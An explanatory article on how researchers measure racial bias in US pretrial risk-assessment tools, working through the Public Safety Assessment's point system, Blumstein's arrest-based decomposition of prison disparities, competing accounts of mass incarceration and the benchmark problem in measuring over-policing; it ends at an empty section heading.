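# Measuring Racism in Criminal Justice Risk-Assessment Tools

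## Risk-assessment tools and research that starts from racism

A risk-assessment tool is a statistical formula that turns facts about a person, such as age and criminal record, into an estimate of how likely that person is to be arrested again, be convicted again or miss a court date. The resulting number or category is called a risk score. Courts, prisons and parole boards across the United States use these scores, and since the mid-2010s researchers have argued over whether the scores reflect racism and how anyone could tell. Many of these researchers start from what historians and social scientists have documented about race in American policing and imprisonment, then look for the same patterns in the data.

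Judges use the tools in bail decisions to predict whether a defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until trial, and at sentencing to predict what someone may do years later. Prison staff use scores to match people with programmes, and parole boards use them to help decide whom to release early. *Risk Assessment*, an explainer that the criminal-justice news site The Appeal published soon after Congress passed the First Step Act of 2018, reported that nearly every state and the federal system had adopted some form of risk assessment. Tools adopted for one purpose are also sometimes used for another. COMPAS, a commercial product that dominates the academic debate, began as case-management software for corrections departments, and judges later used it at sentencing.

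The formulas in risk-assessment tools can be short enough to work out by hand, although people often call the tools artificial intelligence. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithmic prediction, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most tools in use rest on traditional actuarial statistics. They identified only one working system built with more advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board. In *Efficiency vs. Equity*, Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) reviewed 56 studies of American tools and found none that reported deep learning in a courtroom.

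### One formula, worked by hand

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a tool for pretrial decisions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it too, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts adopt the tool. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) describes how Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp built it for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. They gathered 1.5 million pretrial records from nearly 300 jurisdictions, covering October 2001 to December 2011, and used about half of them. They dropped incomplete records and those of defendants who had stayed in jail, since nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. The formula therefore reflects only people whom judges had chosen to release.

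The developers then tested hundreds of facts, including drug use, employment and housing, to see which were associated with trouble before trial, and kept nine. Interview answers did not make the predictions more accurate, so the tool needs no interview.

To weigh the facts against each other they used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. If *p* is the probability of a new arrest and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the facts about a person, the method finds the numbers *b* that best fit the past records in

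log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). Raising *e* to the power *b*₁ gives the odds ratio for the first fact, which is the number that multiplies the odds when that fact is present and everything else stays the same. An odds ratio of 2 would raise someone's chance of arrest from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 33% (odds of 2 to 4). The developers rounded the odds ratios, which made scoring easier but somewhat less precise.

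The PSA has separate scales for missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for the "new criminal arrest" scale:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at the current arrest | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the arrest | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
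| Prior felony conviction | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 13, and a second table converts it to a score from 1 to 6. Zero points give a score of 1, one or two give 2, three or four give 3, five or six give 4, seven or eight give 5, and nine or more give 6.

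Suppose police arrest two 30-year-old men on the same evening for the same shoplifting. One has no record, so he gets no points and a score of 1. The other has a misdemeanor conviction (1 point), served 30 days in jail for it (2), missed a hearing last year (1) and has an open case from the spring (3). His seven points give him a score of 5. The shoplifting itself adds no points on this scale, so the whole difference comes from what police, prosecutors and judges recorded about the second man earlier. Without the open case, he would have four points and a score of 3. Those three points count on the night of his arrest even if a prosecutor dismisses the case a month later.

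A score of 5 does not correspond to a fixed rate of new criminal activity. The Stanford fact sheet reports how often people at each score had new criminal activity in the developers' own data. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports these rates for 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico court districts, where new criminal activity meant any new arrest or criminal charge before the case closed.

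| Score | Developers' data | Two New Mexico districts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 15% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 23% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 30% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 48% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 55% | 40.4% |

The scores rank defendants well by risk, but the risk levels they imply do not hold up, at least at the top, where most New Mexico defendants with the worst possible score had no new arrest or charge. The New Mexico figures may be a little low, because some people in the sample may have stayed in jail, where they had little chance to pick up a new case. Severson and colleagues write that they kept only people whom courts had released, but their table lists just 83.4% of the sample as released.

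Researchers usually summarize the ordering with one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1. The new-arrest scale reached 0.678 in the two New Mexico districts, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools with values between 0.64 and 0.73. These values are better than chance but far from perfect.

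### Where the data come from

Every item in the points table except age reflects something an institution did. The path from a crime to a prison record has several stages, and different people make the decisions at each.

| Stage | Who decides | What the new-arrest scale takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | The person who commits it | Nothing directly |
| Report | Victim or witness | Nothing directly |
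| Arrest | Police | The outcome it predicts |
| Charge | Prosecutor | Input: pending charge |
| Hearings before trial | Defendant and court | Input: missed court dates |
| Conviction | Court | Inputs: misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions |
| Sentence | Judge | Input: prior incarceration |

Victims reported just under half of violent victimizations to police in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*. The share was 73% for robbery, 40% for simple assault, and 24% for rape and sexual assault. These figures come from a household survey, which includes offences whether or not anyone told the police, while the country's other main measure, compiled by the FBI, covers only crimes that reached law enforcement (Lauritsen and Lopez, *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, 2025). Neither source follows named individuals through the courts, so a tool's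 builder can't use them to learn whether a particular defendant committed a crime while awaiting trial.

Reoffending means committing a new crime, whether or not anyone detects it, while rearrest means being arrested again within a set period. Developers mostly train and test their tools on rearrest because it is the outcome they have data on. For the PSA, "arrest" includes a citation or summons as well as a trip to jail. A person can reoffend without being rearrested, and police can arrest someone who has done nothing. The inputs have the same problem, since most convictions and jail sentences began with an arrest. Police decisions therefore affect both the record the formula uses and the event it predicts.

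A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the predicted outcome. In the New Mexico study, the base rate of new arrests and charges was 20%. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research reports a rate of 29.3% for new arrests in Pierce County, Washington. Base rates can also differ between racial groups in one place. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County’s Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson (2024) examined 22,387 felony cases from New Mexico's most populous county and found new criminal activity in 20.9% of cases with Black defendants, 19.6% with Hispanic, 19.5% with white and 15.9% with Native American defendants. They caution that such gaps do not by themselves show a biased prediction. Equal base rates would not show much about bias either, because if police arrested one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate would rise without any change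 in its behaviour.

### Disparity, discrimination and structural racism

Three terms in this literature are often confused, and a hypothetical county may help distinguish them. Suppose that 40 of every 100 Black defendants in the county wait for trial in jail, compared with 30 of every 100 white defendants. This gap is a racial disparity, which means a difference between racial groups in a score, an error rate or a decision, whatever its cause. Here, the cause might be differences in the charges, the defendants' savings or the judges.

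Racial discrimination is treating someone worse because of their race. A judge in this county discriminates if she jails a Black defendant whom she would have released had he been white, with the same charge and the same record. Asking what she would have done had he been white is one way to define "because of race", and scholars dispute whether it is the right one.

Structural racism is racial inequality that results from how institutions work together, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose the county's police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily and so make more arrests there for the same behaviour. Prosecutors file charges in those cases, each open charge adds three points to the next PSA score, and judges rely on the score. Even if every official from the prosecutor onwards applies the same rule to everyone, the gap between 40 and 30 can still appear.

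Claims of disparity, discrimination and structural racism require different evidence. A researcher can compute a disparity from a list of decisions and the race of each person. To show discrimination, the researcher has to compare cases that are alike, or find another way to estimate what the judge would have done if the defendant had been of a different race. Showing structural racism requires evidence about several institutions and the links between them, and data on risk scores and rearrests contain little of that evidence.

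### Two directions of research

Jamelle Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, sorts research on racism and algorithms by its starting point. Some researchers start with an algorithm and a way of measuring it, then connect the result to an idea about racism. Others start with a setting with a well-known legacy of racism and ask what happens when an algorithm is introduced.

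Watson-Daniels's example of research that starts from algorithms and moves to racism is an audit of commercial face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used a dermatologists' scale of skin types to examine two standard collections of test photographs, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. They assembled a new collection with a better balance of gender and skin type, and used it to test three commercial gender-classification systems. The systems performed particularly badly on darker-skinned women. The audit broke down error rates, an ordinary engineering measure, by subgroup. In Watson-Daniels's reading, the link to colorism (prejudice by shade of skin) and male privilege gave those error rates their social meaning.

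Criminal risk assessment is her example of research that went the opposite way, from racism to algorithms. Scholars had documented the racist origins of mass incarceration and the over-policing of Black and brown people before the current debate over algorithms began, and researchers studied the tools because they expected to find problems. She includes ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS in this research, which found that false high-risk scores were more common among Black defendants.

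The two examples use similar techniques, since ProPublica also broke error rates down by group. They differ more in where the correct answers come from. Buolamwini and Gebru could build their own test set, with labels that did not depend on the software companies. Someone studying a risk-assessment tool usually has to take the correct answers from arrest records, which were made by police who are part of the system suspected of racism. Watson-Daniels similarly warns that a model trained on rearrest data is likely to reflect over-policing. A history of racism in criminal justice is therefore a reason to doubt the data used to test a tool as well as the tool itself.

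Watson-Daniels treats the division as rough. In a footnote she grants that the two sides overlap a good deal in earlier papers, that her lists of disciplines are incomplete, and that the field could be divided in many other ways. She keeps the division because it helps locate where meaning gets lost when ideas move from one side to the other. To show how hard that move can be, she cites the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's "New Jim Code", an account of design choices that encode racism. She notes that it has influenced sociologists, but that turning its central ideas into concrete scientific questions is not straightforward.

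For risk-assessment tools the crossing forces at least five choices, and the New Mexico studies show how much hangs on each.

1. Which outcome counts? In Bernalillo County, 30.2% of defendants with the top new-arrest score had some new criminal activity. Only 18.1% had a new felony arrest, and fewer than 3% had one for a felony of the first three degrees. "High risk" describes a rather different person depending on which of those figures the researcher has in mind.

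2. Which inputs are legitimate? The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the tool does not rely on race, ethnicity or geography. It does rely on a record that police and courts created, and a researcher has to decide whether to take that record as a plain fact about the defendant or as partly a fact about them.

3. What is race, for the purpose of the study? Severson and Ferguson treated "Hispanic" as a category alongside "white" and "Black". In the later study of two other districts, race and ethnicity were missing for 64.6% of the sample, and Severson and colleagues could not test the tool's accuracy by race at all.

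4. What should the researcher compare? One can set Black defendants beside white defendants with the same score, or beside white defendants who had the same outcome. One can also compare the tool with a judge working alone, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat as a separate question from whether the tool predicts well. A tool might pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

5. Which decision follows from the score? The PSA does not itself recommend jail or release. Each jurisdiction writes a table that matches scores to conditions. Until April 2023 the table in Bernalillo County assigned the highest combinations of scores to "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions", a category that covered 17.8% of the cases in Severson and Ferguson's sample. Then the courts renamed it as the top level of supervision, because they had never meant the tool to recommend detention. The formula stayed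 the same throughout, and so did the supervision. A researcher who coded the old label as a recommendation to jail people would have found a racial disparity in detention advice, or its absence, in a category that officials could abolish by editing a table.

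## Mass incarceration and where its racial disparity comes from

American state and federal prisons held 1,254,200 people at the end of 2023, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' annual count, *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025). Among those serving sentences of more than a year, 33% were Black and 31% were white, although white Americans are a much larger group. The same count, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Imprisonment Rates In the US By Race, Gender, and Ethnicity*, found that 1,218 of every 100,000 Black adults were serving such a sentence, compared with 231 of every 100,000 white adults. A Black adult was therefore 5.3 times as likely to be serving one.

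Mass incarceration is the large rise in imprisonment that began in the 1970s and fell hardest on Black and poor people. Researchers explain the racial gap in two broad ways. Differential involvement means that members of one group commit more of the crimes that lead to prison. Differential selection means that police, prosecutors and courts treat members of one group more harshly for the same conduct. Both can be true at once, and the balance between them matters for risk-assessment tools because their developers treat arrests, convictions and prison terms as facts about a person.

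The racial disparity in imprisonment predates the prison boom. In *Racism on Trial* (1985), Patrick Langan, then at the Bureau of Justice Statistics, traced it back to the first annual federal records. Black people made up 23% of those entering state prisons in 1926, 36% in 1964 and 46% in 1982, while their share of the population rose only from 9% to 11%. Any explanation of the disparity has to account for this long rise as well as the later surge in the number of prisoners.

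### Four accounts

Michelle Alexander, a civil-rights lawyer, argued in *The New Jim Crow* (2010) that mass incarceration took the place of Jim Crow, the laws that segregated the South until the 1960s. Her argument has roughly four steps.

1. Black and white Americans use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates.
2. The War on Drugs, which Ronald Reagan announced in 1982, gave police money and legal freedom to look for drugs where they chose, and they looked mostly in poor Black neighbourhoods. The Supreme Court made this hard to challenge by demanding proof of deliberate discrimination.
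3. Drug convictions account for more than half of the growth in state prisons between 1985 and 2000.
4. A felony record lets employers, landlords and governments shut people out of jobs, housing, benefits and voting, as Jim Crow laws once did openly by race.

Alexander concludes that the whole process works as a system of racial control and needs only indifference, not hostility, to continue. If she is right, much of the disparity enters early, when police decide where to look, and the Black share of drug arrests should far exceed the Black share of drug offenders. Her third step had support well before her book. In *Race and the War on Drugs*, Tonry (1994) attributed the tripling of prison and jail populations between 1980 and 1993 mainly to more drug convictions and longer drug sentences.

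In essays from the early 2000s, the sociologist Loïc Wacquant described a line of institutions that confined Black Americans: slavery, Jim Crow, the northern ghetto and, since the late 1960s, the prison together with what remained of the ghetto. The first three also supplied cheap labour. When factories left the northern cities, employers no longer needed the ghetto's workers, and governments cut welfare and used prison to manage the people left behind. Wacquant prefers the term "hyperincarceration" because imprisonment fell mainly on poor Black men from particular neighbourhoods, not on the population as a whole. On his account, much of the disparity arises before arrest, in places where joblessness, crime and police are concentrated.

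James Forman Jr., a law professor and former public defender, shares much of Alexander's anger at the system but thinks the analogy with Jim Crow is misleading. In *Racial Critiques of Mass Incarceration* (2012), he pointed out that most prisoners are not there for drugs, and that state prisons hold many more people convicted of violence. He also asked why Washington, a majority-Black city, locked up its Black residents much as other places did. His later book, *Locking Up Our Own* (2017), describes how Black officials, voters and police officers there backed tougher drug and gun enforcement as heroin, and then crack and murder, spread through their neighbourhoods. Many of them also wanted jobs and schools, but what they got was mostly enforcement. If Forman is right, the disparity should follow violence and poverty, and be worst among the least educated Black people.

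In *Locked In* (2017), John Pfaff attributes much of the growth in imprisonment to county prosecutors. Between 1994 and 2008, crime and arrests fell, but prosecutors filed many more felony cases, and the chance that a felony case ended in prison barely changed. His theory mainly explains why prisons grew, since prosecutors could charge everyone more harshly without changing the racial ratio among prisoners. If prosecutors also contribute to the disparity, their effect should appear between arrest and conviction.

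Alexander and her critics disagree partly because they count different things. According to Beck and Blumstein (2017), in *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons*, 16.4% of state prisoners in 2011 were serving time for drug offences. On their figures, about 43.8% of Black and white prisoners taken together were Black. This gives Forman and Pfaff a strong argument, because if the states had released everyone serving time for drugs, about 18% of Black prisoners would have been freed, but the Black share of those remaining would still have been 43.0%.

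However, a count of prisoners on a single day overrepresents people with long sentences. In the same year, drug offences made up 26% of new admissions from the courts in 40 states, against 17% of prisoners, while murder made up 2% of admissions and 12% of prisoners. Admissions are the better count for Alexander's fourth step, which concerns everyone who comes out with a record. They're also more relevant to a risk score, since the Public Safety Assessment adds the same two points for a short sentence as for a long one.

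### Blumstein's decomposition

In *On the Racial Disproportionality of United States' Prison Populations* (1982), the criminologist Alfred Blumstein proposed a way to measure how much of the gap arises after arrest. If race makes no difference to prosecution, conviction, sentence or time served after an arrest, then the Black share of prisoners serving time for any offence, such as robbery, should equal the Black share of people arrested for it.

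For each offence *j*, *B*ⱼ is the Black share of arrests and *F*ⱼ is the share of all prisoners serving time for that offence. Their product, *R*ⱼ, is the expected percentage of all prisoners who are Black and in prison for that offence. The sum over all offences, *R*, is the expected Black percentage of the prison population. Blumstein took the arrests from FBI statistics for 1974 and the prisoners' offences from a survey of state prisoners that year, and counted only Black and white people.

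| Offence | Black share of arrests (*B*ⱼ) | Share of prisoners (*F*ⱼ) | Expected Black prisoners, % of all (*R*ⱼ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and attempted murder | 59.0% | 13.8% | 8.1 |
| Manslaughter | 22.1% | 4.4% | 1.0 |
| Sexual assault | 48.1% | 5.1% | 2.5 |
| Robbery | 62.0% | 22.6% | 14.0 |
| Other assault | 38.6% | 4.8% | 1.9 |
| Burglary | 34.0% | 18.0% | 6.1 |
| Larceny | 34.5% | 6.5% | 2.2 |
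| Auto theft | 36.6% | 1.7% | 0.6 |
| Forgery, fraud, embezzlement | 31.5% | 4.3% | 1.4 |
| Drugs | 23.9% | 4.3% | 1.0 |
| Other | 26.8% | 14.5% | 3.9 |
| Total | | 100% | 42.7 |

Robbery and murder contribute more than half of the total. The actual Black share of prisoners, *Q*, was 48.3%.

To turn the two percentages into one number, Blumstein compared imprisonment rates. The Black rate is the number of Black prisoners divided by the Black population, and the white rate works the same way. He divided the Black-to-white ratio that arrests predict by the ratio that actually held. The population figures cancel, which leaves

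*X* = 100 × *R*(100 − *Q*) / ((100 − *R*)*Q*)

With Blumstein's figures, the top is 42.7 × 51.7 = 2,208 and the bottom is 57.3 × 48.3 = 2,768, so *X* is 80%. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that arrests "explain" 80% of the racial disparity in prisons. The result hardly changed when he used arrests from other years of the 1970s.

The remaining 20%, the difference between 42.7% and 48.3%, amounted to 10,500 of the 187,500 people then in state prisons. Blumstein thought some of this gap might have reasons other than race, such as longer criminal records or more serious versions of the same offence, but he expected that some of it was discrimination.

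The percentage is also easy to misread. In 1979 the Black imprisonment rate was 6.9 times the white rate, and arrests alone would have predicted a ratio of about 5.5, which is 80% of 6.9. Because a ratio of 1 would mean equality, the disparity to be explained is the gap between 1 and 6.9, and arrests account for 77% of it. If police had arrested Black and white people at the same rate for every offence, the formula would still have put the "explained" share at about 14% (1 divided by 6.9).

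### Later estimates

*Racial Disproportionality of U.S. Prison Populations Revisited* (Blumstein, 1993) repeated the calculation for 1991 and got 76%. Drug offences caused the drop. People imprisoned for them had grown from about 5% to 20% of state prisoners, and arrests explain the racial make-up of this group especially poorly. Black people were 40.4% of those arrested for drug offences but 57.7% of those in prison for them.

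A 2014 National Academy of Sciences report then gave much lower figures, 61% for 2004 and 55% for 2008, and concluded that disparities had become much worse. Beck and Blumstein traced most of this fall to record-keeping. Police arrest statistics had no Hispanic category, so most Hispanic arrestees were recorded as white, whereas prison statistics listed Hispanic prisoners separately. Leaving Hispanic prisoners out therefore removes mainly white people from the prison figures but nobody from the arrest figures. For 2011, *X* was 50% with Hispanic prisoners left out, 64% with a quarter of them counted as Black, and 70% with a tenth counted as Black, which is close to how prisoners describe themselves in surveys. Blumstein was defending his own measure, but the correction looks right. It raised the 2011 figure by twenty percentage points, about twice the total change from 1979 to 2011.

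The unexplained share differs greatly between offences.

| Offence | Unexplained by arrests, 1979 | Unexplained by arrests, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 3% | None |
| Aggravated assault | 5% | 39% |
| Robbery | 16% | 28% |
| Rape (2011: all sexual assault) | 26% | 15% |
| Burglary | 33% | 39% |
| Larceny and auto theft | 46% | 21% |
| Drugs | 49% | 46% |
| All offences | 20% | 30% |

Blumstein saw that the unexplained gap in the 1979 column was larger for less serious offences, where officials have more room to weigh things other than the crime itself. Homicide and drugs still fit this pattern in 2011, but aggravated assault does not. Beck and Blumstein describe their results by offence as similar to the earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with the rise from 5% to 39% for aggravated assault. Some of that rise may come from changes in how the two surveys classify assaults. Beck and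 Blumstein do list aggravated assault among the offences that leave officials the most discretion over arrest, labelling and charging.

They also divided the path from arrest to prison into two stages. In 2011, arrests accounted for 77% of the disparity in new admissions from the courts, and admissions accounted for 92% of the disparity among prisoners on a given day. So more of the unexplained gap arose between arrest and admission than in time served. This fits Pfaff's account, though the data do not separate the effects of prosecutors from those of judges and defence lawyers. The gap arose entirely before admission for weapons offences, but at both stages for drug offences. The balance may have shifted since then, because The Marshall Project's *The Growing Racial Disparity in Prison Time* (2019) described research in which Black people were staying longer in state prisons even as their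 arrests and admissions fell.

### Do arrests measure involvement in crime?

Blumstein's calculation starts from arrests, so it measures differential involvement only if the Black share of people arrested for an offence matches the Black share of people who commit it. If police arrest Black people more readily, *B*ⱼ will be too high and the "explained" share will include that bias.

Victims offer a partial check, because someone who came face to face with a robber can usually report the robber's race, whether or not the police hear of the crime. Blumstein cited work by Michael Hindelang, who compared a national victim survey with arrests for 1974. Black people made up 62% of the robbers whom victims described and 62% of people arrested for robbery. For rape the figures were 39% and 48%, and for aggravated assault they were 30% and 41%. The gaps for rape and assault are sizeable, but those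 offences accounted for only a tenth of prisoners, so putting the victims' figures into Blumstein's formula lowers *X* from 80% to about 77%.

Beck and Blumstein made the same comparison for 2010 and found closer agreement. Black people made up 32.5% of the offenders in aggravated assaults and 32.4% of arrestees. For robbery, the figures were 53.8% and 51.5%.

Langan didn't use arrests at all. He asked how many Black people would have entered prison if, for each offence, Black offenders had faced the same chance of prison as white offenders. For robbery in 1979, victims' reports to police implied 209,319 white offenders, and state prisons admitted 7,450 white robbers, or 3.56%. Applying that rate to 313,979 Black offenders gives 11,178 expected admissions. The actual number was 10,205. Over seven common offences, he expected 22,847 Black admissions and counted 27,196, so differences in offending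 could account for 84% of them. The figure for 1982 was 85%, and in 1973 the expected and actual numbers did not differ by a statistically significant amount. His percentage is mathematically the same quantity as Blumstein's *X*, and the two results were close even though they came from very different data.

Langan's test is weakest for property crime. Burglary accounted for about a third of the Black admissions he counted in 1979, but few victims see the burglar. In the 1982 survey, only 248 of 4,870 burglary victims could describe one, and the burglars they saw may not be representative. His data also count crimes rather than criminals, so one man who commits ten robberies counts the same as ten men who commit one each. Langan acknowledged this, and thought the races differed more in how many people offended than in how often each offender committed crimes.

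Drug offences usually have no victim to interview, so neither test covers the crimes at the centre of Alexander's argument. Surveys of drug use are a rough substitute. In a Bureau of Justice Statistics analysis, Black people were 13% of those who admitted using illegal drugs in 1991–93 and 40% of those arrested for drug offences. Using the 13% instead of arrests in Blumstein's formula lowers the explained share for drug prisoners in 1991 from about 50% to 11%. That is too low to take literally, since prisons hold many sellers and the survey counted users. Still, the assumption that arrests reflect offending, which holds up fairly well for robbery, looks very doubtful for drugs.

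### Discrimination inside the explained share

Even where arrests match offending, the 80% can include discrimination, because Blumstein's method takes the mix of offences in prison (the *F*ⱼ column) as given. He acknowledged that anyone who thought robbery or murder was punished too severely because of who commits those crimes would reject this assumption.

A hypothetical state has 100 prisoners, 50 convicted of robbery and 50 of fraud. Black people make up 60% of those arrested for robbery and 30% of those arrested for fraud, and the courts treat all races alike, so 45 of the prisoners are Black. The legislature then triples sentences for robbery. Eventually the prisons hold 150 robbers and 50 fraudsters, and 105 of the 200 prisoners, or 52.5%, are Black. Differences in arrests explain all of the disparity both before and after the change. This would be true even if legislators had tripled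 the sentence because they associated robbery with Black people.

Beck and Blumstein summarize Alexander as blaming the prison gap largely on an intentional emphasis on offences that Black people commit. That overstates the role of intent in her argument, but even if it were accurate, the decomposition would be nearly useless for testing her claim, because the emphasis would raise *F*ⱼ for those offences and the resulting disparity would be counted as explained. A change in whom police arrest would also be counted as explained. Black people were 23.9% of those arrested for drugs in 1974 and 40.4% in 1991. With drug offenders at 20% of prisoners, that shift alone adds about three points to the Black share that Blumstein's method would predict for 1991. If the shift came from where police looked for drug offences, as Alexander holds, then the method attributes a good part of the drug war's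 effect to differential involvement.

Separate acts of discrimination can also cancel out in aggregate figures. Blumstein described a study by Gary LaFree of rape cases in one city, where officials treated Black men harshly when they were accused of attacking white women and leniently when they were accused of attacking Black women. On average, Black defendants were punished about as severely as other defendants. The officials had discriminated against some Black defendants and against Black victims, but a national total would show neither.

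Wacquant would expect a high explained share. If segregation and the loss of work produce more robbery in poor Black neighbourhoods, the arrests may accurately reflect real robberies, and the disparity is still structural racism. Blumstein himself concluded that a large change in the racial mix of prisons would have to come from the social conditions behind serious crime. He and Wacquant disagree about a great deal, but the decomposition cannot show which of them is right on this point, because it starts at arrest.

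This evidence does count against the narrower claim that biased prosecutors and judges account for most of the seven-to-one ratio. That claim is hard to defend for homicide and robbery, where victims' reports or thorough investigation support the arrest figures, but it remains an open question for drug offenses.

### The gap since 2000 and the growing weight of class

The gap has narrowed a good deal since around 2000, although published ratios depend on how researchers count Hispanic prisoners. Counting them separately removes many people from the white group, which raises the ratio.

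| Year | Black rate ÷ white rate | Hispanic prisoners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 6.9 | Counted by race | Blumstein |
| 1990 | 6.8 | Counted by race | Beck and Blumstein |
| 2011 | 4.7 | Counted by race | Beck and Blumstein |
| 2015 | 5.6 | Counted separately | Beck and Blumstein |
| 2023 | 5.3 | Counted separately | Bureau of Justice Statistics |

The National Academies' *America Becoming* (2001) put the ratio at 8.2 in 1999, counting Hispanic people separately. A St. Louis Argus commentary by criminal justice scholars reports that it fell from 8.2 in 2000 to 4.9 in 2020.

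The ratio of Black to white imprisonment rates can fall because the Black rate falls or because the white rate rises. Over the decade to 2023 it fell because the rate for Black adults dropped by 33% and the rate for white adults by only 22%. Comparisons between states can more easily mislead. In 2011 the ratio was 11.5 in Minnesota and 3.2 in Mississippi. But Beck and Blumstein found that states with low ratios tended to imprison a larger share of their people overall, so Mississippi's low ratio is poor evidence of fair treatment.

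Progress has also slowed. The Sentencing Project's *Mass Incarceration Trends* (2026) reports that the prison population grew by 2% in 2022, its first increase in nearly a decade, and by another 2% in 2023. In 2023, the imprisonment rate rose slightly faster for Black adults than for white adults.

The racial disparity in imprisonment narrowed most for drug offences. The commentary in the St. Louis Argus puts the Black-to-white ratio for these offences at 15 to 1 in 2000 and just under 4 to 1 in 2019, and the widest gap is now in violent offences. This supports Alexander's account in one respect and weakens it in another. Drug use does change, and opioids and methamphetamine brought more white people into the courts, but a gap that shrank by three-quarters in two decades was probably due in large part to enforcement. However, the drug war can no longer explain most of the overall disparity,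 which is still above 5 to 1. The remaining disparity seems closer to Forman and Pfaff's account, in which violent offences are central to the prison population.

Class has come to matter more in determining who goes to prison. Becky Pettit and Bruce Western, in *Mass Imprisonment and the Life Course* (2004), estimated the chance that a man would go to prison by his early thirties. Among Black men who had not finished high school, it rose from 17% for those born in the late 1940s to 59% for those born in the late 1960s. It stayed at around 5% for Black men with some college. Christopher Muller and Alexander Roehrkasse, in *Racial and Class Inequality in US Incarceration in the Early Twenty-First Century* (2022), found that racial inequality in prison admissions then fell while inequality by education rose.

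These findings support Wacquant and Forman's argument that talk of a racial caste hides how differently the prison boom treated poor and middle-class Black people. But class does not account for the whole racial gap. Among men born in the late 1960s who had not finished high school, Pettit and Western estimated that white men had an 11% risk of imprisonment, about a fifth of the risk for Black men.

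Criminal records preserve the older pattern after enforcement has changed. In 2000, Black adults were fifteen times as likely as white adults to be in prison for drugs. A man sent to prison that year for selling drugs still gets three points for it on the Public Safety Assessment's new-arrest scale. If police arrest him today, at 45 and with nothing else on his record, those points raise his final score from 1 to 3.

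## Over-policing and how it is measured

Over-policing is enforcement against a group or place that is heavier than its rate of offending would explain. A simple identity separates offending from enforcement:

arrests per resident = offences per resident × arrests per offence

Suppose police make 40 arrests a year per 1,000 residents in one neighbourhood and 10 in another. If the first neighbourhood's crime rate is four times as high, the difference in crime explains the whole gap, and there is no over-policing. If the crime rates are the same, police are making four times as many arrests per crime in the first neighbourhood, and the whole gap is over-policing. The gap could also be a mixture, with twice the crime rate and twice the arrests per crime.

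Over-policing also differs from bias in individual officers. A department will over-police Black drivers if enough of its officers discriminate against them. But it can over-police a neighbourhood without any biased officers if its commanders send more patrols there than the level of crime warrants.

The definition does not specify which offences count. If a police chief sends extra officers to a neighbourhood because of its shootings, drug arrests there will rise too, since more officers see more drug deals. The neighbourhood is then over-policed relative to its level of drug offending. Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether residents get any protection from the shootings.

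### The benchmark problem

Police files contain arrests and stops, but not the offences that nobody noticed or acted on. Researchers therefore have to take the denominator for stop and arrest rates, which they call the benchmark, from another source, and their results depend heavily on which source they choose.

The easiest benchmark is the resident population. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) compiled more than 60 million state patrol stops in 20 states between 2011 and 2015. Relative to their share of the driving-age population, Black drivers were stopped more often than white drivers, and Hispanic drivers less often. Neither result is much evidence about the police, because the groups may differ in how much, where and how fast they drive.

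Counting the people on the road is better. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (2024) did this for Chicago and compared police stops with tickets from automatic cameras. On streets where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers made up about 70% of police stops on average. Camera tickets matched the mix of drivers more closely. No officer chooses whom a camera tickets, so this is fairly good evidence that officers' choices widened the gap. But police also stop cars for faults that cameras don't detect, such as a broken tail light, and those may be more common among poorer drivers.

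For some offences, two reasonable benchmarks give different estimates of over-policing. *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US* (2022) compared marijuana arrests and recorded incidents with self-reported behaviour from surveys. Differences in how many days people used marijuana could not explain the racial gap. The gap shrank when the benchmark was days on which people bought marijuana in public, which Black respondents reported doing more often. Public purchases are a sensible benchmark for testing whether officers treat the offences they can see equally. Use is a better benchmark for a risk-assessment tool, because someone who buys and smokes marijuana at a friend's house has broken the same law but gets no record for it. Legalization reduced arrests of both groups but increased the relative disparity.

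British researchers have the same difficulty with stop and search. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025), which develops a statistical method for London data, cites work linking stops to areas with more inequality and larger minority populations. The method is meant to separate bias in police decisions from differences in demographics, economic conditions and policing priorities. But if those priorities cause the over-policing, adjusting for them removes part of what the researcher wants to measure.

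### Drug sales in Seattle

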